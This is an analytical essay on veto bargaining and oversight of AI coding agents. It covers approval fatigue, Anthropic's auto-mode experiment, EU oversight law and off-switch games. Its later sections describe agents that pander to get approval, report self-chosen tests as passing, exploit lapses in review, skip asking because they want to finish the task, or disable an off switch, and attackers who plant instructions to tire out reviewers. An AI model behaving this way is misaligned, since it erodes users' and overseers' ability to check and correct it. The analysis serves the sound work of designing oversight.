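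A similar difference arises in criminal trials. If a jury can consider only a murder charge but thinks the defendant guilty of something less serious, it must choose between an acquittal and a conviction that is too severe. American law often lets the jury convict the defendant of a lesser offence, such as manslaughter, that the prosecutor did not charge. This rule would never help a prosecutor who could bring any combination of charges, because he could have offered the jury those verdicts himself. It might well help one restricted to a single charge, since some acquittals would become convictions.

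The same applies to a coding agent that asks permission to rewrite a whole module. If it also offers a small patch, a user who would have refused the rewrite gets something useful. But she still depends on which options the agent offers. If she wants a moderate rewrite and sees only the patch and the full rewrite, she is like the principal who wanted 0.7 and had to choose between 0.4 and 1. She can avoid this if she can type her own answer and knows that a moderate rewrite is possible.

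### Why a series of falling offers unravels

In the two-ideal example, offering 1 alone is worth 0.9 to the agent only if a refusal is final. If the agent can propose again and waiting barely lowers either side's payoff, the obvious plan is to ask for 1 first and come down to 0.8 if the principal refuses.

The plan fails because the principal anticipates it. With an ideal of 0.7, she prefers 0.8 to 1, so she refuses 1 and waits. The agent would like to promise never to lower its offer, but if only a principal with an ideal of 0.4 refused 1, the agent would want to offer 0.8 as soon as she did. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that if offers only fall and both sides are patient, the agent gets no more than about 0.8. Being able to ask again then leaves the agent 0.1 worse off. A shop has the same problem when its customers know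 it will eventually cut the price of unsold stock.

### Leapfrogging

The agent can avoid this by starting low, with a proposal slightly below 0.4. A principal with an ideal of 0.4 accepts, since she will get nothing better. A principal with an ideal of 0.7 refuses, because 1 in the next round is just as good for her. The agent infers from her refusal that her ideal is 0.7, so it asks for 1 and has no reason to come down afterwards. Ali and colleagues call this "leapfrogging". It gives the agent about 0.94, the same as the menu, without any promise about future offers.

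A shop could not do this, because the customers willing to pay the most would also take the low price. It works here because a principal can find an action too small as well as too large.

The order of offers depends on how likely each ideal is. With these ideals and very patient parties, the agent leapfrogs at once if the chance that the principal's ideal is 0.7 is between about 0.67 and 0.81. At 0.9, the agent has too much to gain from an early yes to leapfrog first, so it begins by asking for 1. A principal with an ideal of 0.7 accepts about 78% of the time. If the principal says no, the chance that her ideal is 0.7 drops to two in three, and the agent then nearly always leapfrogs. The full sequence is therefore usually 1, then just under 0.4, then 1 again. The agent still averages about 0.94, though its offers might look erratic to an observer.

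### When a second chance helps the agent

Ali and colleagues extend the analysis to a principal whose ideal could be anywhere in a range. The same game can have a good and a bad equilibrium for the agent. In the bad one, the agent lowers its offers quickly in small steps, and a patient principal waits for the one she likes. If the principal might want no change at all, the agent gets only what it would have got by offering everything from the default to its own ideal. In the good equilibrium, it gets nearly as much as it would from offering its best menu.

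In the earlier table, a second chance helps the agent if ideals near 0 are more likely. Offering everything is then the best menu, so both equilibria give the agent 0.417, compared with 0.385 from a single final offer. If ideals near 1 are more likely, the best menu is a single offer of 1, which gives the agent 0.625. A second chance cannot improve on that, and it can lower the agent's result to 0.583 if the principal expects the agent to give way. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to norms, meaning what each side has come to expect of the other, but the theory does not predict which norm will prevail.

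### Refusing a tolerable offer to get a better one

A principal who refuses an offer that she prefers to the default risks being left with the default if the agent may not come back. Cameron and McCarty describe a two-round model in which bargaining may break down after a refusal. In the two-ideal example, a principal with an ideal of 0.7 ends up 0.3 from her ideal if she accepts 1. If she refuses, she ends up 0.1 away if the agent returns with 0.8, and 0.7 away if it does not return. She should therefore accept 1 if the chance of a breakdown is at least one in three. In Cameron and McCarty's own example, with ideals of 0.6 and 0.25, the compromise is so close to what the more moderate principal wants that she should accept the first offer only if the chance of a breakdown is at least 60%.

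Some risk of breakdown therefore helps the agent, because it makes a strategy of falling offers effective. When the risk is one in three, the agent gets 1 from a principal with an ideal of 0.7 and usually still gets 0.8 from the other, for an average of 0.953, which is even more than it gets with the menu. An agent that could commit to a long enough delay before its second offer would do equally well.

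Refusing a proposal carries close to zero risk when a coding agent keeps working after a refusal, unless the product stops the agent after repeated refusals. A user who finds a proposal tolerable but too sweeping therefore has good reason to reject it and wait for another, as long as reading the next one takes her little time.

Cameron and McCarty call such refusals by US presidents strategic vetoes. The theory predicts that presidents will veto important bills more often, since these are likely to come back, but less often at the end of a legislative session, when there is no time for another version. Cameron's study of the period since the Second World War found substantial support for the model, including concessions after a veto and fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a session.

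A president may also veto a bill on one subject to seem harder to please on the next subject. If Congress anticipates this, it should make generous proposals early in his term, when he has most to gain from a tough reputation. McCarty found that congressional support for presidents' positions declines over time when the other party controls Congress, but not when the president's own party does.

A rival explanation for vetoes is that Congress sends the president a bill it knows he will reject, so that voters will think him extreme. John Gilmour, a political scientist, found that newspapers had predicted most vetoes. He took this as evidence for the rival explanation, since a veto should be a surprise if Congress had misjudged what the president would accept. The evidence is not conclusive, because a veto is also easy to predict when the president announces his intentions.

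### Threats before the proposal

The principal can say beforehand what she would refuse, but in the two-ideal example this achieves nothing. If the agent responded to a threat to refuse 1 by offering 0.8, the principal would make the threat whether her ideal was 0.4 or 0.7, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, showed that threats can work if some principals want nearly the same as the agent. Suppose there is a third possibility, an ideal of 0.95, and the probabilities are as follows:

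| Ideal | Probability | She says | Agent proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | "Go ahead" | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | "I will refuse" | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | "I will refuse" | 0.8 |

A principal with an ideal of 0.95 has no reason to threaten a veto, since 1 is closer to her ideal than 0.8. The agent can therefore believe her when she says "go ahead". After a threat, there is a 62.5% chance that she would accept 1, so the agent prefers to propose 0.8, which she is sure to accept. Across both messages the agent averages 0.92, compared with 0.85 if she says nothing and it proposes 1. A principal with an ideal of 0.7 who threatens a veto is bluffing, because she would have accepted 1.

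In Matthews's model, the principal can convey only which of two groups she belongs to. If the agent believed a precise statement of her ideal, it would propose the most she would accept, so she would understate her ideal. The agent proposes its favourite to one group and a compromise to the other. Only the compromise is ever vetoed, because the agent proposes its favourite only when it is sure she will accept it, whereas some principals who threaten a veto want too little to accept even the compromise. In this example, a principal who wanted 0.3 would still refuse 0.8.

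*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* shows that, under fairly common conditions, both sides do better when the agent offers a range of options than when it waits for the principal to threaten a veto. An agent that lowers a single compromise gets less from everyone who accepts it, but if it lowers the bottom of a range, principals who want more than that still choose more. The agent therefore gives up less by going lower, so it is willing to go further.

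The evidence on threats is good by the standards of the subject. In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann used 443 episodes of bargaining between presidents and Congress from 1946 to 1992 to compare Matthews's model with a rival in which a threat works by committing the president. Cameron and McCarty judge that the results strongly support Matthews's model, and report similar findings from the Clinton and George W. Bush years.

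### Proposing what looks acceptable

An agent that fears refusal may also change which project it proposes. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent that values every project exactly as the principal does. The two disagree only about the default, which has value only to the principal.

In their example, project A is worth either 1 or 7 and project B either 4 or 6. All four combinations are equally likely, and only the agent knows which one holds. Suppose the default is worth 5.2 to the principal. If the agent always recommended the better project, a recommendation of A would mean that A is worth 7, and she would accept. A recommendation of B would mean only that A is worth 1. B would still be worth 5 on average, so she would refuse it, even though B has the higher average value before any recommendation.

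The agent would then never recommend B, so honest recommendations cannot last. In equilibrium, when A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, the agent recommends A a third of the time. Che and colleagues call this pandering, since the agent recommends the worse project to improve the chance of acceptance. Pandering makes a recommendation of B more credible, because the agent now recommends B less often when it is worth only 4. The average value of a recommended B rises to exactly 5.2. The principal accepts it one time in four, which makes the agent indifferent between a certain 1 from A and a one-in-four chance of 4 from B.

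The principal averages 5.75, less than the 6 she would get if she let the agent choose. Che and colleagues prove that full delegation beats this kind of recommendation whenever pandering occurs. They also find that a better default can leave her worse off. When the default is worth 5 or less, the agent recommends honestly and she averages 6. As the default's value rises to 5.5, her average falls to 5.5 because the agent panders more. Above that value, no recommendation persuades her.

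Here the two sides agree completely about A and B, unlike the adviser and the city, who disagreed about how much the bridge and the pool were each worth. An agent may therefore propose a worse option even when its only bias is a preference for doing something over doing nothing. For example, if a user regularly refuses unfamiliar fixes, an agent trained to get its work approved would have some reason to propose a familiar fix that it expects to work less well.

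### Evidence that the agent chooses

So far the principal has known her own ideal. If she does not, the agent can try to change her mind by producing evidence. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), the agent can design any test but must report the result truthfully.

In their worked example, the default is 0, the agent wants 1, and the principal's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal. With no evidence, the principal's ideal is 0 on average, so she refuses any increase. If she could learn her ideal exactly but the agent could not, the agent's best proposal would be 2/3. She would accept it if her ideal turned out to be at least 1/3, which happens a third of the time.

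The agent does better with a test that shows only whether the principal's ideal is above −1/3. The principal passes two times in three, and her ideal then averages 1/3, so she is just willing to accept 2/3. The same proposal now succeeds twice as often, because the test does not distinguish a principal who wants 0.9 from one who would rather have stayed at 0.

She gains nothing from this evidence. Her average loss is 0.333, the same as if she had refused everything, whereas knowing her ideal exactly would have cut it to 0.185. Given what she knows, she is still right to accept after a pass, and the harm comes from the agent's choice of where to set the threshold for passing.

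Kim and colleagues prove that the agent never needs anything more complex than a yes-or-no test of this kind. If the agent already knows that the principal wants some increase, it does best to reveal nothing, because evidence would only make the outcome less predictable. The result also depends on the agent being unable to lie. If it could, it would report a pass every time, and the principal would ignore the report.

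A coding agent may truthfully report "all tests passed" when it chose or wrote the tests itself. The user learns more from the detailed results, or from a test she picked before the agent began.

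## Approval without scrutiny: attention, habit and real authority

Detailed test results help only a user who reads them. The analysis so far assumes that the principal considers every proposal and works out what it implies. But a programmer who has approved forty commands this morning may approve the next one without reading it, in which case her power to veto won't protect her from a bad command.

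### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over a company's directors, the directors may follow the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

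In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance. The agent looks for a good project, and the principal can spend time studying the possible projects herself. At least one of them would do her serious harm, so she would not pick one blindly. If she has learned nothing, the agent's favourite is still worth something to her on average, so approving it is better than refusing it. She could overrule him, but he has real authority over the decision when she approves his choice without knowing enough to judge it.

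The agent gains real authority when the principal is overloaded or in a hurry. For example, outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it is finished. One way to measure real authority is to count how often a superior overrules her subordinates. Aghion and Tirole warn that this count needs correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. This happens in the earlier equilibrium, where the principal approved everything.

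### Why closer checking can backfire

Closer checking gives the principal more control, but it can also discourage the agent from looking for good projects. Let E be the chance that she finds out which project is best for her, and e the chance that the agent finds his own favourite. If she finds out, she carries out her best project, which is worth B. If only he does, she approves his favourite, which is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. Before the cost of checking, she can expect

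E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

The agent's knowledge affects the outcome only when the principal has not found out for herself, which happens with probability 1 − E. The more she checks, the less the agent gains from his effort, e, so he makes less of it.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.8, and the agent finds his favourite with probability 0.9 × (1 − E).

| She finds out (E) | Agent finds out (e) | Her payoff | Her payoff if e had stayed at 90% |
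|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 72 | 72 |
| 20% | 72% | 66 | 78 |
| 50% | 45% | 68 | 86 |
| 80% | 18% | 83 | 94 |

In this example, a little checking is worse for her than none, even if it takes her no effort. Checking helps her only if her own chance of finding out is above 61%.

A manager would find it hard to keep a promise not to check an agent's proposals. If the agent worked hard because he trusted the promise, she would still gain by checking, and he knows this. Aghion and Tirole find that a manager can benefit from having more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because her overload makes it believable that she will leave them alone.

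The result depends on the principal being able to replace the agent's project with her own. If she could only refuse, she would have no reason to turn down a project that was better than nothing, so her checking would not make the agent worse off. The result also depends on the agent's job being to find something new. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking makes the agent behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement.

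A gate that screens for destructive commands is more like a tax audit than a search for projects. An AI agent's effort also depends largely on its training and settings, so checking its commands probably reduces that effort only slightly. The other part of the theory applies more directly, since a user who doesn't understand a command has the same reason to approve it as an uninformed manager has to approve a project.

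### What a review is worth

Checking takes time even when it discourages nobody. A review is worth making if

share of bad proposals × chance of catching one × harm > cost of the review

Suppose a bad command does $5,000 of damage, a careful review catches 90% of bad commands, and each review costs $1, which is a minute of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. A review prevents $4.50 of damage on average if one command in 1,000 is bad, but only 45 cents if one in 10,000 is. Reviews are worth their cost only if more than one command in 4,500 is bad.

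A more reliable agent therefore gets less scrutiny, and this can cancel out the gain in safety.

| Bad commands | Does review pay? | Cost of reviews per 1,000 commands | Damage per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Yes | $1,000 | $500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | No | $0 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | No | $0 | $500 |

When the agent improves from one bad command in 1,000 to one in 5,000, the damage doubles because the user stops checking. She is still better off, since her total cost falls from $1,500 to $1,000. But anyone who bears the damage without doing the reviewing, such as a customer whose data the command deletes, is worse off. Without review, an agent ten times as reliable as the original does as much damage as the original did with review.

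Reviewing one command can also make it harder to review the next one well. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges 25 commands perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further command, down to a minimum of 20%. An automatic filter decided which of 125 test commands to send to this reviewer. When it sent 64% of them, 42% of the dangerous commands got through, compared with 57% when it sent all of them. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only what would happen if people tired in this way.

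### An agent that exploits the lack of scrutiny

The calculation so far treats the share of bad commands as fixed, as it would be if they were honest mistakes. An agent that gains from bad commands could behave well until the user stops checking, and then start proposing them. Its good record would be accurate but would no longer predict what the agent does next.

Suppose the agent can tell how often the principal reviews, but not which commands she will pick. If she never reviews, it makes so many bad proposals that reviewing becomes worthwhile. If she reviews everything, it stops making them, and reviewing becomes a waste of time. In the only stable outcome, she reviews some commands at random and one in 4,500 of the agent's commands is bad, which is the rate at which she is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing.

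How often she must review depends on how much the agent loses when she catches a bad command, compared with what it gains when one gets through. If the loss is nine times the gain, reviewing one command in nine is enough to deter the agent. If the loss is less than a ninth of the gain, even reviewing every command would not deter it, because she would still miss one bad command in ten. It is unclear how much an AI agent loses when a user catches it, since that depends on whether its developer learns of the attempt and changes the training.

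An outsider can also exploit inattention by planting instructions that lead the agent to wear its user down. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious command among 50 harmless ones. If the filter sends 88% of the harmless commands to the reviewer, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If the filter sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches the malicious one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause such fatigue. Perplexity, a maker of AI search tools, and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation.

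### Anthropic's test of human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

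The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts allow a fuller comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either the tester or the machine stop a command would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the machine alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the machine blocked and about 5% of those it allowed, so they were a poor backup, at least when they were paying this little attention.

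Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The machine's refusal rate did not change. This looks like fatigue or habit, although Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, and they would probably have missed more dangerous commands at any point in the session.

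The artificial project is a more serious limitation. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so by the review-cost calculation they had little reason to read closely. People probably take more care with a live database they are responsible for. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtler one would be harder to spot even for someone reading closely.

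Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. A system that blocked everything would have scored 100% on dangerous commands, so auto mode's score means little without its rate of false alarms. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account, put that rate at 0.4% of actions in ordinary use by the company's employees, which is too low for indiscriminate blocking to explain the gap between 89% and 13.6%. But the gap is between auto mode and an inattentive person, and the earlier account concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

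The testers may still have behaved reasonably. A three-second glance costs 5 cents at the programmer's hourly rate. If it catches 13.6% of bad commands, each of which would do $5,000 of damage, it pays for itself as long as at least one command in 13,600 is bad. At one in 10,000, a glance is still worthwhile, but a careful review would cost more than it saved. A user who glances at every command may be spending her time well, but neither she nor anyone who relies on her should count on her approval as a safeguard.

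### What users do in their own projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in its earlier account. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But careful review could also produce a high rate. If one command in 1,000 were bad, a reviewer who rejected every bad command and nothing else would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for single commands. They are evidently willing to say no when they have a view on what the agent should do. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command does, and rejecting it early saves more work, so reviewing it is more likely to be worth the time. The difference in rejection rates does not prove that users neglect commands, but it is consistent with users saving their attention for proposals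 that are more often worth changing.

Many users remove the gate. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A user who writes such a rule may think she has made a narrow exception when she has in effect delegated fully.

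Experience seems to change how people supervise as well as how much. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarising another Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They let the agent start, then step in when something looks wrong. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation, in which the agent needs no prior approval but the principal can stop the agent later at a cost. This gives the agent more freedom than an approval gate but less than full delegation.

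Anthropic also compared actual harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

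These figures come from real work, but they are harder to interpret than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have had riskier tasks or less experience. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. For instance, if the systems flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous attempt, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage. A model, not a person, judged both the harm and what the user had asked for. The result agrees with the experiment, but it does not show how much harm a given user would avoid by switching modes.

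### Other studies of people supervising agents

People did much better in an independent experiment where bad actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, payments and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

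The group with rules stopped the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, and let 148 of 245 run. Yan estimates that individual approval stopped 20 percentage points more, or about 60%, and the automated reviewer about 14 points more. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, they approved 133 themselves when the software asked.

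The share of bad actions that Anthropic's testers caught was less than a quarter of the share caught by Yan's participants using individual approval. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the review-cost model suggests one likely reason. When seven actions in 18 are bad, close reading is soon worth the effort, and 18 prompts are too few to tire most people. Yan's experiment shows that people can use a gate reasonably well under those conditions, but not that they would keep doing so for a month with an agent that rarely oversteps.

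In programming, a visible failure seems to restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants could question the agent and edit the code, which gave them more power than a veto would, but they found and fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

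Participants resolved the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Across all the tasks, participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who had not.

Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants had resolved the hidden error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time they needed to fix it. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, apparently because advanced programmers were better able to judge the work. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

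*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Participants said their scrutiny depended on trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They set firmer limits on sensitive data and destructive actions. This fits the review-cost model well, but it is self-reported, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were poor judges of whether they had caught the error. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

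The approver also usually has work of her own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a user has to pursue her goal while judging each step's accuracy, safety and possible consequences. She also sees the agent's answer before forming her own, which makes her more likely to agree with it.

Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people watching an agent browse websites that used manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or unfavourable default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen. Two participants looked only at the tab the agent had opened and missed the manipulated alternatives in other tabs.

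### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, so a coding agent does not fall under the rule merely because it acts on its own. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 14 does not generally require someone to approve each action in advance.

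The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Awareness may not be enough. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants at the start that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, yet in the first round of three tasks they resolved 28% of the hidden errors. In the second round, after seeing how their own solutions had done, they resolved 51%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that showing overseers their own misses would help more than a general warning.

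The law goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Double-checking works best when both people are careful. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%. Two who each catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would catch about 25%, or less if they tend to miss the same errors.

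Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

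## When an AI agent has reason to ask

Some gates, like the one OpenAI trained into its ChatGPT agent, depend on the agent choosing to ask for approval. They protect the user only as far as the agent has a reason to ask.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can bypass human control. The paper responds to the worry that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the agent can take a proposed action at once, stop, or wait for the principal to approve or refuse the action. Waiting amounts to veto-based delegation with doing nothing as the default. Unlike the agents in most of the earlier models, this one has no bias. Its goal is whatever is good for the principal, but it is unsure what that is, while the principal knows.

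Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise.

- Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Stopping yields 0.
- Asking yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 if she judges perfectly, because she approves the action when it is good and refuses it when it is bad.

The agent therefore asks, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a principal who judges perfectly is never worse than acting or stopping without asking, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information cannot hurt a decision-maker. Here the information is the principal's answer, which tells the agent whether the action is good before it acts.

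The result depends on four conditions, any of which can fail: the agent is uncertain, the principal judges well, the two share goals, and the principal knows whatever the agent knows.

### An agent that is sure of itself

The more confident the agent is, the less it gains by asking. The last column of the table replaces the perfect judge with a principal who approves every good action but stops only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers.

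| Chance the action is good | Act | Ask a perfect judge | Ask an inattentive principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | −3.64 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4.54 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.64 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.73 |

At 99%, even a perfect judge adds only 0.2, so the agent should act without asking if interrupting the principal would do more harm than that. An agent that is certain gains nothing from asking, and if the principal might answer wrongly, it does better not to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the principal first communicates her preferences. If she is not fully rational, only an uncertain agent leaves its off switch working.

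Confidence is harmful only when it is unjustified. An agent that puts the chance at 99% when it is really 80% would pass up a gain of 4 to avoid asking a question. Making the agent as doubtful as possible doesn't solve this. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their simulated agent more uncertain than its evidence warranted, it had more reason to wait but was worth less to its user. Its value fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

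The agent may also become less uncertain about what the principal wants. In the game, it can learn this only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and decide for itself. A coding agent that can read months of a user's messages has such a source.

### A principal who judges badly

In the 80% row, asking the inattentive principal yields 8 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20 = 4.54. This is better than acting by only 0.54 instead of 4, so acting is better if the time and delay of asking reduce the payoff by more than 0.54. The figures are only an illustration, since the payoffs are invented and the catch rate comes from a different setting.

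If this principal also refused more than 6.8% of good actions, the agent would do better to act without asking, even if asking took no time or effort. A principal who refuses at random is never worth asking, because her answer gives no information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike.

Their own model of an error-prone principal assumes that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She approves an action worth u with probability

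1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

where a larger β means more errors. If β is 20, she approves 62% of the good actions in this example and 27% of the bad ones. She stops far more bad actions than the inattentive principal does, yet asking her yields only 3.90, less than acting, because she also turns down 38% of the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to principals whose errors don't follow this formula.

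### An agent that wants the action for its own sake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume no built-in conflict between the agent and the principal. In their account, the agent's goals go wrong only because nobody can write down the principal's goals completely in advance. But training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks could create a real conflict.

Suppose the agent gets a private bonus whenever the action goes ahead, and asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.5. With a perfect judge, the agent still prefers to ask unless the bonus is above 17.5. With the inattentive principal, it acts without asking once the bonus is just over 1.6. A principal who rarely catches bad actions therefore lets them through and also gives an agent with a mild preference for finishing the job almost no reason to consult her.

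### An agent that knows more than the principal

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) modeled an agent and a principal who each know things the other does not. They found that even an agent that shares the goals of a perfectly rational principal should sometimes act without asking.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent does not, but it knows whether the code it has is legacy code, which suits only version 1.0, or modern code, which suits only version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

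| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the principal learns nothing about the code from its request. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would average −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it would average 2. The two sides average 1 overall.

They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can now infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75, although the agent sometimes runs legacy code on the wrong system.

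Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, the agent may ask a better-informed principal fewer questions. They describe a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask. If she sees the whole number, the agent should ask about only one type of code. The full number lets her avoid the single disastrous combination of version and code, but only if she can infer from the request which type of code the agent has.

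An agent that could explain what it knew would not need to communicate this indirectly. In the first example, if it always asked and said which code it had, the average would rise to 2. But a little more communication can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the best agent always asks, but hardly ever asks once one more possible message is added.

The agent and the user share payoffs, so an agent that skips a question in these examples is doing what is best for the user on average. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything the user cares about, in which case an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise it is still a concern. They leave open whether such examples are common in practice.

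### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, an existing agent, which is not trained further, proposes an action. A control layer added to the agent then chooses either "play", which carries out the proposal, or "ask". At the same time, the person chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the layer asks and she oversees, she can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down. If the layer plays, she cannot override it, even if she chose to oversee. Overman and Bayati excluded overrides deliberately, to study what would make an agent defer when nobody can force it to.

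According to their main theorem, if the agent gains by switching from "ask" to "play" at some point, the switch cannot make the person worse off. This requires two conditions:

- **A shared potential.** The game must be a "Markov potential game", in which a single function records what either player gains by changing its own behaviour. In a one-step version of the game, this means that her intervention must be worth exactly as much to the agent as to her, leaving aside the costs of asking and overseeing.
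- **The ask-burden assumption.** Any part of her payoff that the shared function leaves out must not fall when the agent stops asking. This excludes a person who benefits from the questions themselves.

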